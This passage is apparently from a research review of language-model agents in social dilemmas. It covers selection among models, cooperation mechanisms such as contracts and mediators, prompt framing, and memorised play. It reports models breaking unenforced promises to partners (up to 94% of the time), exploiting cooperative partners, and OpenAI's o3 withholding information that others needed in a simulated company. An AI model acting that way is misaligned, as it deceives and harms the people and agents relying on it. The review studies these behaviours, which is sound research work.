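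An early version of the work used six models and a different copying rule, under which the half of the population with higher payoffs always survived unchanged. Comparing the two versions gives some idea of how much the results depend on the models and the rule. In the common-pool game, welfare was 73% in groups of four and 5% in groups of 64, a contrast similar to that in the current version. But in the public goods game, welfare was 20% in groups of four and 12% in groups of 64. The evidence that small groups help is therefore stronger for shared stocks than for public goods.

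The winning model also changed. In the early version, exploitative strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 won all 100 public goods runs in groups of 64. In the current version, selfish strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini were the most common in that condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in both versions, so its success depended on the other models and on the copying rule.

### Why aggression fails in pairs and succeeds in crowds

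Aggressive agents usually lost in the two-player experiments, while selfish ones mostly won in large groups. Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent conflict and leaves open whether the method of selection or the number of agents explains it. A more direct explanation is that a player in a pair knows who defected and can retaliate against that partner alone. When one of GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies met a cooperative one, each earned about 1.08 points a round, close to the result of constant mutual defection. Two cooperative strategies earned 3.00 each. Provoking its partner therefore lost the aggressor nearly two points a round, and its initial gain from defecting was negligible over 1,000 rounds.

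An agent in an anonymous group can retaliate only against the whole group. A strategy typical of GPT-5.4 Mini's collective set keeps contributing as long as at least half the group did so in the previous round. In a group of 64, up to 32 agents could free-ride and players with this strategy would still contribute. A stricter rule would stop the free-riders, but it would also make cooperation collapse after a few defections.

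The studies of pairs and the studies of crowds also differ in their models, instructions, game lengths and copying rules, so comparing them is not a controlled test of the explanation. Experiments on pairs with hidden identities, or on crowds in which agents could single out free-riders, would test it more directly.

Zúñiga Bolívar describes the crowd experiments as showing that newer models worsen outcomes for society. The early version of the paper reporting those experiments makes that claim, but the current version does not. Its results compare three recent models and different group sizes, so they are not evidence that cooperation declines from one model generation to the next.

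### Who compares with whom

Huynh and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect of size. Selection favoured the model that contributed least when the population was small, and a fair contributor when it was larger. However, they varied how many agents could imitate one another and kept the number who played together at six.

In their collective-risk game, each of six players starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reach 120, everyone keeps their remaining units. Otherwise, everyone loses them with probability p. A fair share is 2 units a round, or 20 in all. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always gave exactly this much. Qwen3-235B typically gave 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last.

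Suppose five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent play in this way when p = 0.9. Their contributions come to 118, so the group misses its target by 2 units. Each Gemini agent's expected payoff is then 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, and the Qwen agent's is 0.1 × 22 = 2.2. In a group of six Gemini agents, each would have kept 20 units. The Qwen agent therefore lowers its own expected payoff by almost 18 units, but that payoff is still the highest in its group.

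If those six agents are the whole population, they can compare themselves only with one another, and Qwen's small lead helps it spread. If the population is 30 agents at different tables, others copy the Gemini agents that earn 20 units at successful tables. In real games, the Qwen agent did not always skip the last round, and tables with five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in 11 of 30 games.

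Huynh and colleagues fed the payoffs from real games among five models into the imitation formula. In a population of six, the process favoured Qwen3-235B at every risk level they tested. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target 47% of the time under selection, compared with 76% if the model had been chosen at random. In a population of 30, the process still favoured Qwen at p = 0.1, but it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. The switch to Gemini required only seven or eight agents. It did not occur when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models, so it is less certain which model is favoured than why the switch happens.

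The two research groups' results are therefore compatible. Cooperation does best when agents play in small groups and can compare their earnings with those of agents in other groups. In a related experiment cited by Huynh and colleagues, Luis Celiktemel and colleagues let the prompts of language-model agents evolve. The prompts came to favor defection when individuals competed but stayed cooperative when whole groups competed.

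Real buyers may resemble either case. A firm is like a player at a single table if it judges its purchasing agent by whether it beats rivals in the same auctions. If it also sees how agents perform in other, better-run markets, it has a reason to copy the cooperative ones. The simulations assume that everyone can see what others earn and switch models at no cost. Brand loyalty or the expense of changing suppliers would slow the copying of both selfish and cooperative models.

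## Rules that make cooperation pay

A marketplace designer usually cannot choose which models customers send or how those models were trained, but can often set the rules for how the models interact. Tewolde and colleagues tested how much such rules matter by changing them while keeping the models and dilemmas fixed. They compared four kinds of rule change, which they call cooperation mechanisms. Each leaves players free to act as they would in the original game, adds no points to the game, and does not require players to care about one another.

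### Four ways to change a game

Their prisoner's dilemma has smaller payoffs than the usual version:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does.

In the repeated game, the same players meet again after each round with a known probability. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when that probability is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2.

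Under reputation, players get new partners every round and see a record of what those partners did before. The simpler version shows only the partner's own recent games. The fuller version adds those of the partner's former partners, and so on, which helps a player tell justified punishment from selfishness.

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. A good plan for this game is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If the partner delegates, a player earns 2 points by delegating too, 1 by defecting independently and 0 by cooperating independently. If the partner does not delegate, the mediator defects, as a selfish player would have done. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better whenever the partner delegates. A plan that cooperates even when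 only one player delegates would expose that player to a partner who defects.

A contract attaches a payment to an action. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives the example of roommates who agree that whoever leaves a mess pays for the next cleaning. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma anyone who defects must pay the partner t points. If the partner cooperates, a player now earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If the partner defects, the player earns t by cooperating and 1 − t + t = 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel. Cooperating is better in both cases when

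t > 1.

With a payment of 2 points, the game becomes:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **First player defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each pair of moves still produces the same total, but a player now earns 1 point less by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Selfish players also have a reason to sign the contract, since they can expect 2 points each with it and 1 each without it.

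### What the theory promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If every player strictly prefers some outcome of a game to one of its Nash equilibria, such as mutual defection, each mechanism lets self-interested players reach that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain by departing from the plan at any point, even after someone else has. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round.

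The proof uses the logic of grim trigger throughout. With a mediator, for example, each player proposes the good plan, approves only that plan and delegates to the mediator if it wins. If any other plan wins, everyone defects.

The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. If everyone else plans to reject the contract and defect, one player's signature has no effect, so that player does best to defect too.

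The guarantee is also weaker for some of the rules the models played under. Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium under the simpler kind of reputation and under any version that shows just the last few rounds. Such an equilibrium may rest on threats that a player would not want to carry out.

### What six models did

The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Each model's prompt set the goal of maximising its own total points and used neutral labels for the moves. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma, and a trust game in which two cooperators get 10 points each but the second player can take all 20 by refusing to share.

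Every combination of models played three times under each mechanism except reputation, which mixed all six models in one pool. In the games with repetition or reputation, the models saw the last three rounds and were told there was an 80% chance of another round. The researchers always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight to reduce the influence of luck. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players voted on which to use.

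The scores below run from 0, what players earn if everyone defects, to 1, what they earn if everyone cooperates fully. The figures for each game come from rescaling the published payoffs:

| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
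| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, longer chain | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All the mechanisms helped, but some helped much more than others. Contracts did best on average, mainly because of their results in the public goods game, where withholding contributions hurts everyone in the group but a contract penalizes only the player who held back.

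In the trust game, however, repetition worked better than contracts or mediators. To work, a contract in this game must take more than 10 points from a second player who keeps everything, so the modest payments that work in the prisoner's dilemma have no effect. Most models proposed a contract that made cooperation stable in only 50 to 67% of cases, compared with 83% for Claude.

### Why reputation did badly

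Reputation is harder for players to use than a contract, because a signed contract changes the payoffs directly, while players have to interpret a record of past games. In their written reasons, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of cases under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism.

The models also gave their partners little reason to build a good reputation. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut in 50 to 100% of first rounds, so most players soon had a bad record.

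Tewolde suggests that the agents may have struggled because they had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting the histories, and stresses that the experiment tested particular designs, not reputation in general. Other designs have done better. In the donor games with gossip, a short public message about each donor was enough to get most donors to give. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) reports that a system in which prompted agents maintain reputations, and their network of contacts changes in response, prevented cooperation from collapsing.

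### Why selection helped

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. They started with equal shares of all six models and, in each of 1,000 steps, multiplied each model's share by a number that grows exponentially with its current payoff. Unlike a Moran process, this calculation is deterministic. If one model consistently earns 0.1 points less per game than another, the ratio of its share to the other's falls by a factor of about 22,000 over the 1,000 steps.

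In single rounds, selection made things slightly worse. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, doing so about half the time in the prisoner's dilemma. A partner's cooperation gives a defector 3 points instead of 1, so a defector who meets all six models equally often should average

1 + 2 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1.17 points.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini without reasoning earned exactly that, while GPT-4o earned 0.72. As GPT-4o disappeared, the others could no longer exploit it, and their earnings fell to 1 point each.

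Under repetition, mediators and contracts, the models that earned least were mostly those that failed to use the mechanism, so removing them left partners that used it. This matters most in groups of three, where one unreliable player can ruin the result for everyone. If half the population cooperates reliably, only one group in eight consists entirely of reliable players, compared with almost three in four if 90% of the population does. In the public goods game with repetition, selection raised the average score from 0.33 to 0.99.

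The outcome is almost the reverse of the collapse that Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They studied anonymous groups of 64, where agents could not reward or charge particular members. They conclude that deployments of that size need supporting institutions, such as reputation systems, communication channels or limits on what agents may do.

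Contracts could in principle work in large groups too. When a pot doubles and n players share it, a free-rider gains 1 − 2/n points by withholding 1 point. That is 0.97 in a group of 64, so a charge of 1 point would still outweigh the gain. In practice, though, someone has to observe who contributed, and Tewolde and colleagues' contracts take effect only if everybody signs. If each player independently signs 95% of the time, everyone will sign in 86% of groups of three but only about 4% of groups of 64. Nobody has yet tested these mechanisms on language models in groups of that size.

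### What the results say about capability

The average scores of the individual models were:

| Model | Single round | Repetition | Reputation, partner's record | Reputation, longer chain | Mediator | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning on | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
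| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o was the most cooperative of the six models in single rounds, but it earned the least under repetition, mediators and contracts, where cooperating would have been in its own interest. It fell furthest short with mediators, to which it often failed to delegate. In some cases it worked out that one move was best whatever the others did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Its cooperation in single rounds may come from the same habit of choosing at random, in which case it would be poor evidence of a generous disposition.

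The newer models, by contrast, defected when defection gave them the higher payoff and mostly cooperated when the rules gave cooperation the higher payoff, at least with mediators and contracts. The researchers had GPT-5.2, itself one of the six entrants, classify the models' written reasons. It classified most as appeals to the player's own payoff and hardly any as appeals to the common good. Low cooperation in a single round therefore poorly predicts how a capable model will behave under rules that reward cooperation.

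However, earnings did not rise steadily with capability. Qwen3-30B, the cheapest model to run, did best under both kinds of reputation. Turning on reasoning in Gemini made little difference to its earnings under repetition or with a mediator, lowered them slightly with contracts and raised them slightly with reputation. Because the underlying model was the same with and without reasoning, this is some evidence that reasoning does not explain the difference between the newer models and GPT-4o.

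Players can also earn more at others' expense under contracts, because the payments can move points from one player to another. This makes scores above 1 possible. Claude's low score of 0.56 comes entirely from the public goods game, where it earned less than if everyone had defected. It averaged about 0.85 in the other three dilemmas. Its public goods results varied so much across the three repetitions that it must have averaged less than half a point in at least one of them. The game's own lowest payoff is half a point, so contract payments must have taken Claude below that. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, a weakness that mostly disappeared once selection had removed the occasional defectors.

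### How firm the ranking is

Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that three repetitions of each match-up are too few to compare individual pairs of models. The averages are more reliable because they rest on more than 50,000 decisions, but the gap between repetition and mediators is still smaller than the variation from one dilemma to another. The selection results are also calculated as if every payoff were exact, so luck could affect which model comes to dominate.

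The short history should not have ruled out cooperation. The temptation to defect is strongest in the trust game, where a second player who keeps everything immediately gains 10 points. With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, that player would expect to lose about 11.7 points over three rounds of mutual defection, at 6 points per round. The threat of three such rounds is therefore just enough to deter keeping everything.

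For the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also tried records of two and four rounds, and continuation probabilities of 70% and 90%. Repetition produced higher average payoffs than reputation at every setting, at 1.77 to 1.86 points compared with 1.32 to 1.54. But the main setting happened to give the lowest score of the five for both repetition and the fuller kind of reputation, so the main results may somewhat understate both.

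The same data weaken the conclusion that information about former partners does more harm than good. The fuller record produced higher payoffs than the simpler one in two of the five settings. Reputation also tended to work better when another round was less likely, which is hard to explain by self-interest, since a good reputation is worth less when the game may soon end.

GPT-5.2 ran with little reasoning to limit costs. More reasoning might have helped it interpret reputations, or led it to look harder for ways to exploit its partners. All six models now have successors, and the experiment does not show how much better those would do.

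### Similar partners

A fifth mechanism is to tell the players how similar they are, without changing the payoffs. Suppose a player in a single-round prisoner's dilemma believes that its partner will copy its choice with probability b and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns an expected 2b points and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 1/2. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, because the player's choice does not cause the partner's.

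*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer than the original six. Without a similarity score, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of those eight switched to full cooperation once the stated similarity reached 60 to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

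When the researchers calculated similarity scores from the models' real answers to questions about moral choices or personality, pairs recovered about 72% of the possible gain. Kundu and colleagues rank similarity second among all the mechanisms, just above mediators, but they compare its result in the prisoner's dilemma with averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, repetition scored 0.77, mediators 0.83 and contracts 0.84, which would put similarity fourth.

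A bigger problem is that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when told that the similarity score came from coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about how a partner will behave. Anyone who could invent a high score could therefore exploit them.

### Contracts the models negotiate themselves

The contracts in these games were simple, with one number for each move. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, gave six models a harder task. Two copies of a model cross a small board of red and blue squares. Each holds chips of mostly one colour and must use a matching chip to enter a square, so they often need each other's chips. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's moves later, but nothing enforces these promises. The models broke 32% of them on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94%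 for Qwen-3-30B.

Contracts enforced by a program raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player depended on the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with these contracts and 61% without a contract. When the contract was in ordinary language and another model decided which moves it covered, both reached the goal 46% of the time, less often than with no contract. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal. But players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, and often cited the contract as the reason.

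Contracts also helped less when players were in unequal positions. Where only one player needed help, program-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but brought the stronger player no significant gain, so a selfish stronger player would have had little reason to sign. The stronger player could have asked for more in return, but in 49% of these games the contract had each side pay for the same number of squares.

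## How instructions, wording and partners change a model's play

Repetition, contracts and mediators change what a player can gain by cooperating, but the text around a game can change a model's play even when the payoffs stay the same. This helps to explain why experiments disagree about particular models. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in every round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026), models played copies of themselves for 16 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 31 and 49 points. Constant cooperation would have earned 64 and constant defection 32. The two experiments differed in payoffs, length and wording, so only experiments that change one input at a time can show why Claude Sonnet 4 played differently.

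### The stated goal

A single sentence about the goal can change how a model plays. When the prompt told models to maximise their points, three of the five that Pal and colleagues tested stopped cooperating on the first move. In Rehm's fishery, agents were far more willing to vote for their own removal when given a sentence about duty to the community, and far less willing when given one about self-interest.

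Those models moved in the direction the wording suggested, but some instructions don't suggest an obvious direction. Cuhel, Za and Panos tested seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* and found that identical instructions about "rationality" pushed different model families in opposite directions. The word is ambiguous because theorists disagree about what a rational player should do when the partner is likely to make the same choice.

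A prompt that states no goal is not neutral either, because the model has to infer one, and a game described in payoffs suggests maximising them. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) gave nine models no goal in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. In the version without a moral story, the models cooperated between 0 and 34% of the time. Half of their partners always cooperated and half always defected, so a model that copied its partner's last move would have cooperated about half the time, more than any of the nine did.

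### The story around the payoffs

Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, separated the effect of the story from that of the payoffs by combining four single-round games with five stories. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played each of the 20 combinations 300 times. The stories were a summit between two countries, a meeting of chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a talk between friends. All four games used the same numbers in different places. A player's own points were:

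| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In the prisoner's delight, cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. In snowdrift and the stag hunt, the better move depends on the partner.

With most stories, GPT-4 defected in the first two games and cooperated in the last two. A player who assumed its partner would cooperate and chose the best reply would do the same. Llama 2 distinguished the games better than GPT-4 did, but the story affected its choices more. GPT-3.5 seldom cooperated, and its choices depended more on the story than on the game.

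Presenting the game as a talk between friends raised cooperation in all three models. Meeting only once is normally a reason to defect, but when GPT-4 was asked for its reasons, it once said it should cooperate because the friends would face this choice only once and could not repair lost trust.

Backmann and colleagues used stories in which cooperating is also the morally right choice. Two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. Two makers of household cleaner choose between a safe formula and a cheaper, polluting one. Two AI companies decide whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. If 100 new users are available, each company gets 50 when both respect privacy, and a lone violator gets 75. When both violate it, the scandal leaves them 30 each. The cooperation rates, averaged over both games and all three stories, were:

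| Model | No moral story | Moral story | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 48.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 28.8 |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 7.9 |

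The moral stories raised cooperation in every model and changed the ranking only slightly. Comparing models across different settings would still be misleading. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a moral story looks about as cooperative as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without one, but Claude cooperated nearly twice as often when both were given the same stories.

Most models cooperated most in the joint venture story, where cheating hurts only the partner, and least in the privacy story, where it hurts outsiders. The seriousness of the harm therefore does not explain which story produced the most cooperation. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players matters, because they are partners in the joint venture and competitors in the other two stories. All nine models also cooperated less when a low payoff could end the run.

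Presenting a game with a new story does not always change how a model plays. Llama 3.3 hardly changed its play when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a community project, but it was already contributing almost all its tokens, so it had little room to give more. It had more room to increase in Backmann and colleagues' games, where it started at 20%.

Rewording a prompt without changing its content made little difference in one check. Backmann and colleagues wrote three paraphrases for each of two set-ups, and the cooperation rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points. But *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presenting the same persona in a different format could change how much the players cooperated. Ong (2026), in *Impact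 of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, found that phrasing can also lead models to make assumptions about the repeated prisoner's dilemma that persist when they reason in steps. Two paraphrased set-ups are therefore too few to conclude that wording has little effect.

### Partners who are likely to choose alike

As part of a study of more than 200,000 decisions, presented at a 2026 workshop, Cuhel and colleagues tested whether a model that cooperates more with a copy of itself does so because it favours its own kind. They separated whether the partner is the same model from whether it will reach the same conclusion, since the two usually go together. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices matched.

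The payoffs show why matching choices could matter to a selfish player. Take the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and suppose a model believes that its partner will make the same choice with probability q and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating earns an expected 3q points. Defecting earns

q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. At q = 0.9, it earns 2.7 points and defecting earns 1.4. At q = 0.5, when the partner's choice is unrelated to the model's own, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 3. This calculation doesn't depend on who the partner is. But a model that valued its copy's success as an end in itself would have a reason to help the copy even if their choices were unrelated.

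Philosophers call this kind of reasoning evidential decision theory, because it treats a choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do. Under causal decision theory, a player considers only what a choice causes, and so should defect however similar the players are. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models leaned further towards the evidential view. If that trend continues, greater capability could lead similar models to cooperate more with each other without making them more generous.

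Kundu and colleagues' own experiments, in which a prompt states how similar the two players are, support the selfish interpretation. The models' written reasoning often appealed to the player's own payoff at every level of similarity, and rarely to the general welfare. The models also responded to payoffs roughly as the theory predicts. When a partner's cooperation brought 3 extra points, the similarity at which cooperating becomes worthwhile fell from 50% to 20%. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B then almost always cooperated once the similarity score reached 10 to 30%.

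Small changes in wording could still override the calculation. Kundu and colleagues abandoned their first phrase, "you are X% similar to your opponent", because models interpreted it in at least three incompatible ways. When they expressed the scores as differences, so that "80% similar" became "20% different", Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude Haiku 4.5 never cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash's play hardly changed. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

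A partner's behaviour also affects how much a model cooperates, and it affects some models more than others. In Backmann and colleagues' analysis, the partner's behaviour was the best predictor of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated, but one of the weakest for Llama 3.3. Claude would therefore look less cooperative relative to Llama if all the partners in an experiment were hostile than if they were friendly.

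### Teams and rivals

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested a theory about people, that repeated meetings and rivalry between groups together produce more cooperation than either does alone. Six copies of a small open model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the moves had neutral names. In one condition everyone played everyone, without teams. In another, two teams of three played only against each other. In the last, agents had teams but played both team-mates and rivals. Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times per model and found these cooperation rates:

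| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Team-mates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The results for Qwen3 and Phi-4 fit the theory, and those for Cogito do not. But the agents' stated goal changed along with the teams. Agents aimed for the highest personal score without teams, the highest team score with rivals only, and both in the last condition.

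A team score removes the dilemma between team-mates, because cooperating raises the score whatever the other team-mate does. Two team-mates add 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Most of the extra cooperation occurred between team-mates, so the models may simply have been pursuing the goal in their prompt. Rivalry alone did not change Qwen3's cooperation, and it lowered Phi-4's.

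In opening rounds, when agents did not know whom they faced, cooperation also rose from 27 to 39% for Qwen3 and from 29 to 43% for Phi-4. The shared score could explain this as well, because two of an agent's five possible partners were team-mates. A condition with a team score but no rival team would show whether rivalry increases cooperation further.

### Recalling the game or working it out

The prisoner's dilemma appears so often in textbooks and online that a model might recognise it and repeat what it has read. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choices, it often mistook other games for the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers can test for recall by disguising the game, or by changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer no longer applies.

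In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), copies of four open models from 2024 played 50 rounds. When asked only for a move, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in every round, although the prompt named mutual defection as the equilibrium. The smaller Llama 3 8B almost always defected. The larger models kept cooperating when the game's name was removed or its payoffs were rescaled, but stopped when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

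Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. No model settled into full cooperation in any of the social dilemmas among them. The models did not switch to skilled selfish play either, since Qwen2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games, Llama 3 8B in 8% and Llama 3 70B in none. The larger models' perfect cooperation in the named game therefore depended on two words and is poor evidence that they understood the benefits of cooperating.

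Measurements inside the networks are consistent with this. For each of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, the researchers calculated whether the model would have produced "Cooperate" or "Defect" if processing had stopped there. "Defect" was more likely throughout the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% before the final layer reduced it to 39%. In Llama 3 70B, it was 82% after the final layer. The researchers could switch the smaller model's choice from defection to cooperation by adjusting its internal activity along a single direction.

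Newer models do not seem to need descriptive names for the moves in order to cooperate. Pal and colleagues' five models usually opened with cooperation although the moves were just L and R. They might have recognised the game from its familiar payoffs, so this does not rule out recall. Changes in play that follow real changes in incentives are better evidence of reasoning. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to defection when matches became too short for cooperation to be worthwhile. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that all the models it tested became more selfish on average under harsher payoffs and more cooperative under milder ones.

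Georgousis and colleagues changed the move names and the payoffs separately. One version kept the prisoner's dilemma payoffs but called the moves "stag" and "hare", and another used stag hunt payoffs. They conclude that the models remain limited in how well they respond to changed incentives and apply their reasoning to altered games.

Recall still affects later models in at least one game outside social dilemmas. Co and Konuganti, in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on chess positions under ordinary rules and under a variant in which captures also destroy neighbouring pieces. The models' moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the variant as under ordinary rules. More reasoning narrowed the gap. The researchers chose positions where the best ordinary move is a blunder in the variant,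 so the gap would probably be smaller in an average position.

### From games to working agents

A model that recognizes it is in an economics experiment may play as people do in such experiments, but behave differently when it buys supplies for a company. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes signs of such recognition in a model playing against tit-for-tat. A method that translates the model's internal activity into words repeatedly produced "strategy", "behavior" and the Chinese for "some players". This is a single case study, and it does not show that recognition changed the model's choices.

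There is little evidence that play in games predicts behaviour in realistic work. Cuhel and colleagues forecast a model's choices in new scenarios after observing it in 5 to 10 others, and their forecasts accounted for 51% of the variation on average. However, all the scenarios were games, so this shows that models have somewhat stable habits within games. Tewolde lists agentic markets and problems framed around real situations as future work.

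In the closest comparison among existing experiments, a model's cooperation in one task would have been a poor guide to its behavior in another. OpenAI's o3 preserved Borah's shared pool in every run when the players had equal powers, but it withheld information that others needed in Yadav and colleagues' simulated company. The two tasks differ in many ways.

### What a study must hold fixed

Researchers can credit a difference between two models to capability only if both models have the same goal, story, names for the moves, payoffs and partners, see the same record of past rounds, and have the same information about when the game ends. They also need to test more than one prompt, because models can respond differently to the same change. In Backmann and colleagues' games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated slightly more than GPT-4o mini when there was no moral story, but GPT-4o mini cooperated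 20 points more when there was one.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested six models at ten payoff scales, which changed the numbers but not the incentives. The models' responses showed no shared pattern, and the correlation between any two models averaged −0.08. A study therefore needs several versions of the prompt and should report whether the difference between models persists across them.

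The models compared should also differ as little as possible except in capability, as when the same model plays with reasoning on and off. In Backmann and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated 5 to 7 percentage points less than DeepSeek-V3, while the moral stories raised each model's rate by 15 to 17 points. Comparing sizes within one family has limited value because the difference can depend on wording. Llama 3 8B and 70B played the named prisoner's dilemma in opposite ways, but the larger model's full cooperation disappeared without the familiar labels.

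Finally, researchers need to test understanding separately from the cooperation rate. They can ask the model questions about the rules, or change the payoffs so that a different move becomes best and check whether the model switches to it. Cogito cooperated more in every condition than the other two models Tonini and Galke tested, but it did worst on questions about the rules and the state of play, so its high cooperation rate is weak evidence of either capability or goodwill.

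## Differences between developers and between model generations

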